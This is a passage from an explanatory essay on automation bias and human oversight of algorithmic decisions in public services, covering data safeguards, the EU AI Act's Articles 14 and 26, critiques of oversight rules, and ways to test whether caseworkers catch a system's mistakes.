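None of these measures helps officials who are not free to act on what they find. Between 2014 and 2019, Polish employment offices used an algorithm that sorted jobseekers into three categories, which determined how much support they received. Advisers could override it, but according to the EDPS they had heavy workloads, too little training and no clear guidance on when to do so. The EDPS also reports that some local managers discouraged or prohibited overrides because they feared scrutiny from above.

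The EDPS adopts four conditions for effective oversight from research by Sterz and colleagues:

- the system lets the official intervene and override its decision;
- she has the information she needs to judge that decision;
- she has the freedom to override it in practice;
- she intends to protect the people affected.

The FernUniversität in Hagen's *Automation Bias als Rechtsproblem* (2023), a poster on a project by Ruschemeier and Hondrich, treats verifiability as the minimum requirement for human oversight. Verifiability depends on how complicated the output is to check and how well users can check it, and strength in one factor does not make up for weakness in the other.

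A simple model shows what this means. Suppose that the evidence of a mistake is in the file with probability *e*, that the official looks at it with probability *l*, recognises the mistake with probability *r*, and acts on it with probability *a*, each given that the previous step succeeded. She then corrects the mistake with probability

*e* × *l* × *r* × *a*.

With invented values of 0.9, 0.5, 0.8 and 0.9, the official corrects about 32 per cent of mistakes. A warning that raised *l* from 0.5 to 0.9 would increase this to 58 per cent. But if the evidence were in the file in only one case in ten, the same warning would raise the share from about 4 to 6 per cent. Where most mistakes come from the records, improving the data will help more than making the official more attentive.

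### Safeguards on the data

Different faults in a file need different evidence to reveal them.

| Fault | What would reveal it | Possible safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| The software misread a correct payslip | The payslip | Show the source record beside the recommendation |
| The income is correct but covers last year | The period of the record | Show the origin and period of every figure |
| Two registers agree because one copied the other | The history of the entry | Record where each entry came from |
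| The register lists a partner who has moved out | The claimant, her landlord or a visit | Ask the claimant before deciding |

The best evidence for showing officials the source record comes from real decisions in Allegheny County, where call workers could open the original database and seem to have compensated for many miscalculated scores. But every worker had this access, so nobody knows how they would have done without it.

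Recording where data came from and why they were collected is a sensible response to failures like Robodebt, in which the annual figures did not show when people had earned the money. But officials might not notice a label such as "tax register, whole of last year". An experiment could test whether they do. If the label doubled the share of officials who questioned Marta's income, from 20 to 40 per cent, researchers would need about 80 officials with the label and 80 without it to have a good chance of detecting the difference.

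Often the authority need not depend on anyone noticing the problem. If the data include the period each record covers, a fixed rule can stop every claim in which the income does not cover the month in question. In a similar example from the EDPS, a welfare system hands a case to an official when the income records conflict with the income the claimant declared. Marta's software found this conflict but turned it into a proposed refusal. If it had instead prompted the caseworker for Marta's September earnings, the caseworker would not have had a wrong answer on the screen to accept.

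Asking the claimant is the only safeguard in the table that can reveal a fault that the file contains no evidence of. In the Michigan review of fraud findings, the agency reversed roughly 1,000 findings, or 7 per cent of those reviewed, after reaching the claimant and obtaining new information. Calling these people before accusing them would have helped them more.

Inviting people to correct a figure can also go badly wrong, as Robodebt showed. The authority has to reach the person, explain what it will use the figure for (as case officers did in Swedish student aid), and avoid treating silence as agreement. All this evidence comes from the history of particular programmes rather than controlled comparisons, but unlike the experiments on warnings and explanations, it concerns real claimants and records.

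### What the EU's AI Act requires

The AI Act is in force, but its duties for high-risk systems do not apply yet. These systems include many of those used in education, asylum, criminal justice and public services. The European Commission estimated that they would make up 5 to 15 per cent of AI systems on the EU market.

Article 14 obliges the *provider*, usually the company that develops the system, to design it so that people can oversee it effectively. The provider must enable them to "remain aware" of their possible tendency to over-rely on the output, which the article calls automation bias. Laux and Ruschemeier believe this is the first provision in EU law to name a cognitive bias. They found nothing in the legislative history that explains why it names only this bias and not, for instance, algorithm aversion.

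Article 26 sets out the duties of the *deployer*, such as a benefit office that uses the system. Its second paragraph requires the office to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Its fourth paragraph requires an office that controls the input data to ensure that they are relevant and sufficiently representative for the system's intended purpose. Relevance is close to suitability as used here, and last year's income is arguably not relevant to a claim for September. The fourth paragraph does not expressly require each entry to be correct, although data protection law separately requires personal data to be accurate. A benefit office chooses which figures to import from the tax register, although it does not maintain the register.

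These duties don't cover every system that officials may defer to. Laux and Ruschemeier doubt that the SCHUFA credit score counts as AI under the Act. The fixed rule that compared Marta's 2,000 euros with the limit of 1,500 might not count either, although a caseworker can defer to such a rule just as easily as to a machine-learning model.

Article 6(3) creates another gap by letting a provider decide that its system is not high-risk even though it belongs to a listed area, for example because it is not meant to replace or influence a completed human assessment without proper human review. Laux and Ruschemeier object that people may rely too much on a system whatever the provider intended, and that no supervisory authority reviews the provider's assessment before the system goes on the market. They suggest requiring providers to consider the safeguards against automation bias before they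 use the exception.

### Who is responsible for the bias

Laux and Ruschemeier argue that a provider has not done enough once it has issued a warning about automation bias. Article 14 requires effective oversight, so in their view a provider must also find out whether its measures make people aware of the bias. Providers can object that they control only some of its causes. A provider designs the screen and writes the instructions, but it does not decide how many files a caseworker handles in a day or whether her manager tolerates overrides. Laux and Ruschemeier agree that the Act's division of duties fits the causes of the bias badly. They read Article 26 as giving deployers a similar duty for the causes that deployers control.

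In the experiment on staff selection, only one of the two instructions made people check more, but a company could include either in its manual and claim that it had raised awareness.

Laux and Ruschemeier point out that the consequences of wrong overrides fall on the deployer and the people affected, so a provider that fears a fine may also encourage too much doubt about its software. Suppose the software is right in 95 of 100 cases and officials correct one of the five mistakes, leaving four. After a stern warning, they correct three mistakes but also overturn four correct recommendations. Six decisions are then wrong instead of four, even though the warning reduced automation bias.

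It would be hard to prove in court that a particular official showed automation bias. Laux and Ruschemeier explain that a single decision is rarely enough evidence and that re-creating the situation experimentally would usually be too expensive. They expect courts to rely on psychologists who examine working conditions, including what officials knew about the bias and how quickly they decided. Timestamps can show that a decision was made too quickly for anyone to have read the file, but they can't confirm that an official understood it.

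Courts would also need to know what the right decision was. Laux and Ruschemeier give the example of a hiring system whose provider considers it fair if women's selection rate is at least 80 per cent of men's. If it selects three of ten women and four of ten men, the ratio is 75 per cent and the system fails this test. But the numbers selected differ by only one person, so an overseer might reasonably judge the selection fair, and accepting it would not be clear evidence of automation bias.

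Meeting the Act's requirements would not settle whether a decision counts as automated under Article 22 of the GDPR. Zerilli et al. add that automation bias may have legal consequences for British departments that rely on automation.

### When oversight justifies a bad system

Ben Green, who studies algorithms and public policy, has a more fundamental objection to oversight rules. According to Lee and colleagues' summary of his 2022 article, these rules have repeatedly legitimised algorithmic systems whose underlying problems remained unsolved. Once an official signs every case, the system complies with the rule, which reduces the pressure to repair the data or abandon the system.

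The EDPS similarly concludes that organisations that expect people to catch errors may neglect to test the software, even though the errors can be subtle and people may have little time to find them. It cites the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge, who pointed out in 1983 that designers automate a job because the system does it better than a person, then ask a person to monitor whether the system is doing it well.

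Oversight can also be too weak to change anything. In 2020 the English exams regulator Ofqual used an algorithm to standardise school grades, and about 40 per cent of students received lower grades than their teachers had predicted. The EDPS notes that an external advisory group existed but had no power to alter how the algorithm was applied.

Human judgement can still improve on a flawed system. Lee and colleagues cite a study by Cheng and colleagues of call workers in Allegheny County. The algorithm alone would have produced a gap of 20 per cent between the rates at which Black and white children were referred for investigation, but the workers' judgement reduced it to 9 per cent. Green's objection to what oversight rules allow authorities to do is compatible with individual officials helping in this way.

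Whether a rule requiring human oversight helps depends largely on what the authority would do without it. Weak oversight probably protects some people if the authority would otherwise run the same software with no official at all. It does harm if the authority would otherwise have corrected the software or not bought it, because it makes a bad system acceptable.

### Testing oversight before deployment

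Green's objection is much weaker if an authority may rely on its officials' oversight only after showing that they catch mistakes. Laux and Ruschemeier call testing every oversight arrangement for automation bias a possible "gold standard", but they expect lawmakers and standards bodies to be reluctant to require something so costly. As an alternative, they suggest a checklist of causes and remedies that psychologists have verified. They also want the technical standards under the Act to refer to the current state of research, so that the requirements change as knowledge improves. A checklist would be cheaper, but for now it would have to rely largely on experiments with students.

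A basic test need not take much staff time. Suppose that 60 caseworkers each decide 40 files, and that the software's recommendation is wrong for four of them. Half the caseworkers see the recommendations and half do not, so each group makes 120 decisions on files where the software is wrong. If 54 of these decisions are wrong with the software and 24 without it, the recommendations raised the error rate from 20 to 45 per cent. The margin of error on this 25-point increase is about 11 points, or somewhat more because each person decides several files. At ten minutes per file, the test takes 400 working hours, which is little for an office that decides 100,000 claims a year.

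The authority could then estimate the harm. If the software gave wrong recommendations on 5 per cent of those 100,000 claims, and officials followed 45 per cent of those recommendations, they would decide about 2,250 claims wrongly. The authority could use the remaining files in the test to measure how much the software helps when it is right, and compare that benefit with the harm.

Caseworkers who know they are being tested may be more careful than usual, and their trust in the software may grow after months of correct recommendations. The authority would therefore have to repeat the test with planted files after the system is in use.

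The planted files should include each kind of fault in the table above, because officials who reliably spot a misread payslip may still accept a correct income figure from the wrong year. Nothing in the file can show whether a partner has moved out without updating the register, so the authority will have to let caseworkers check by telephone.
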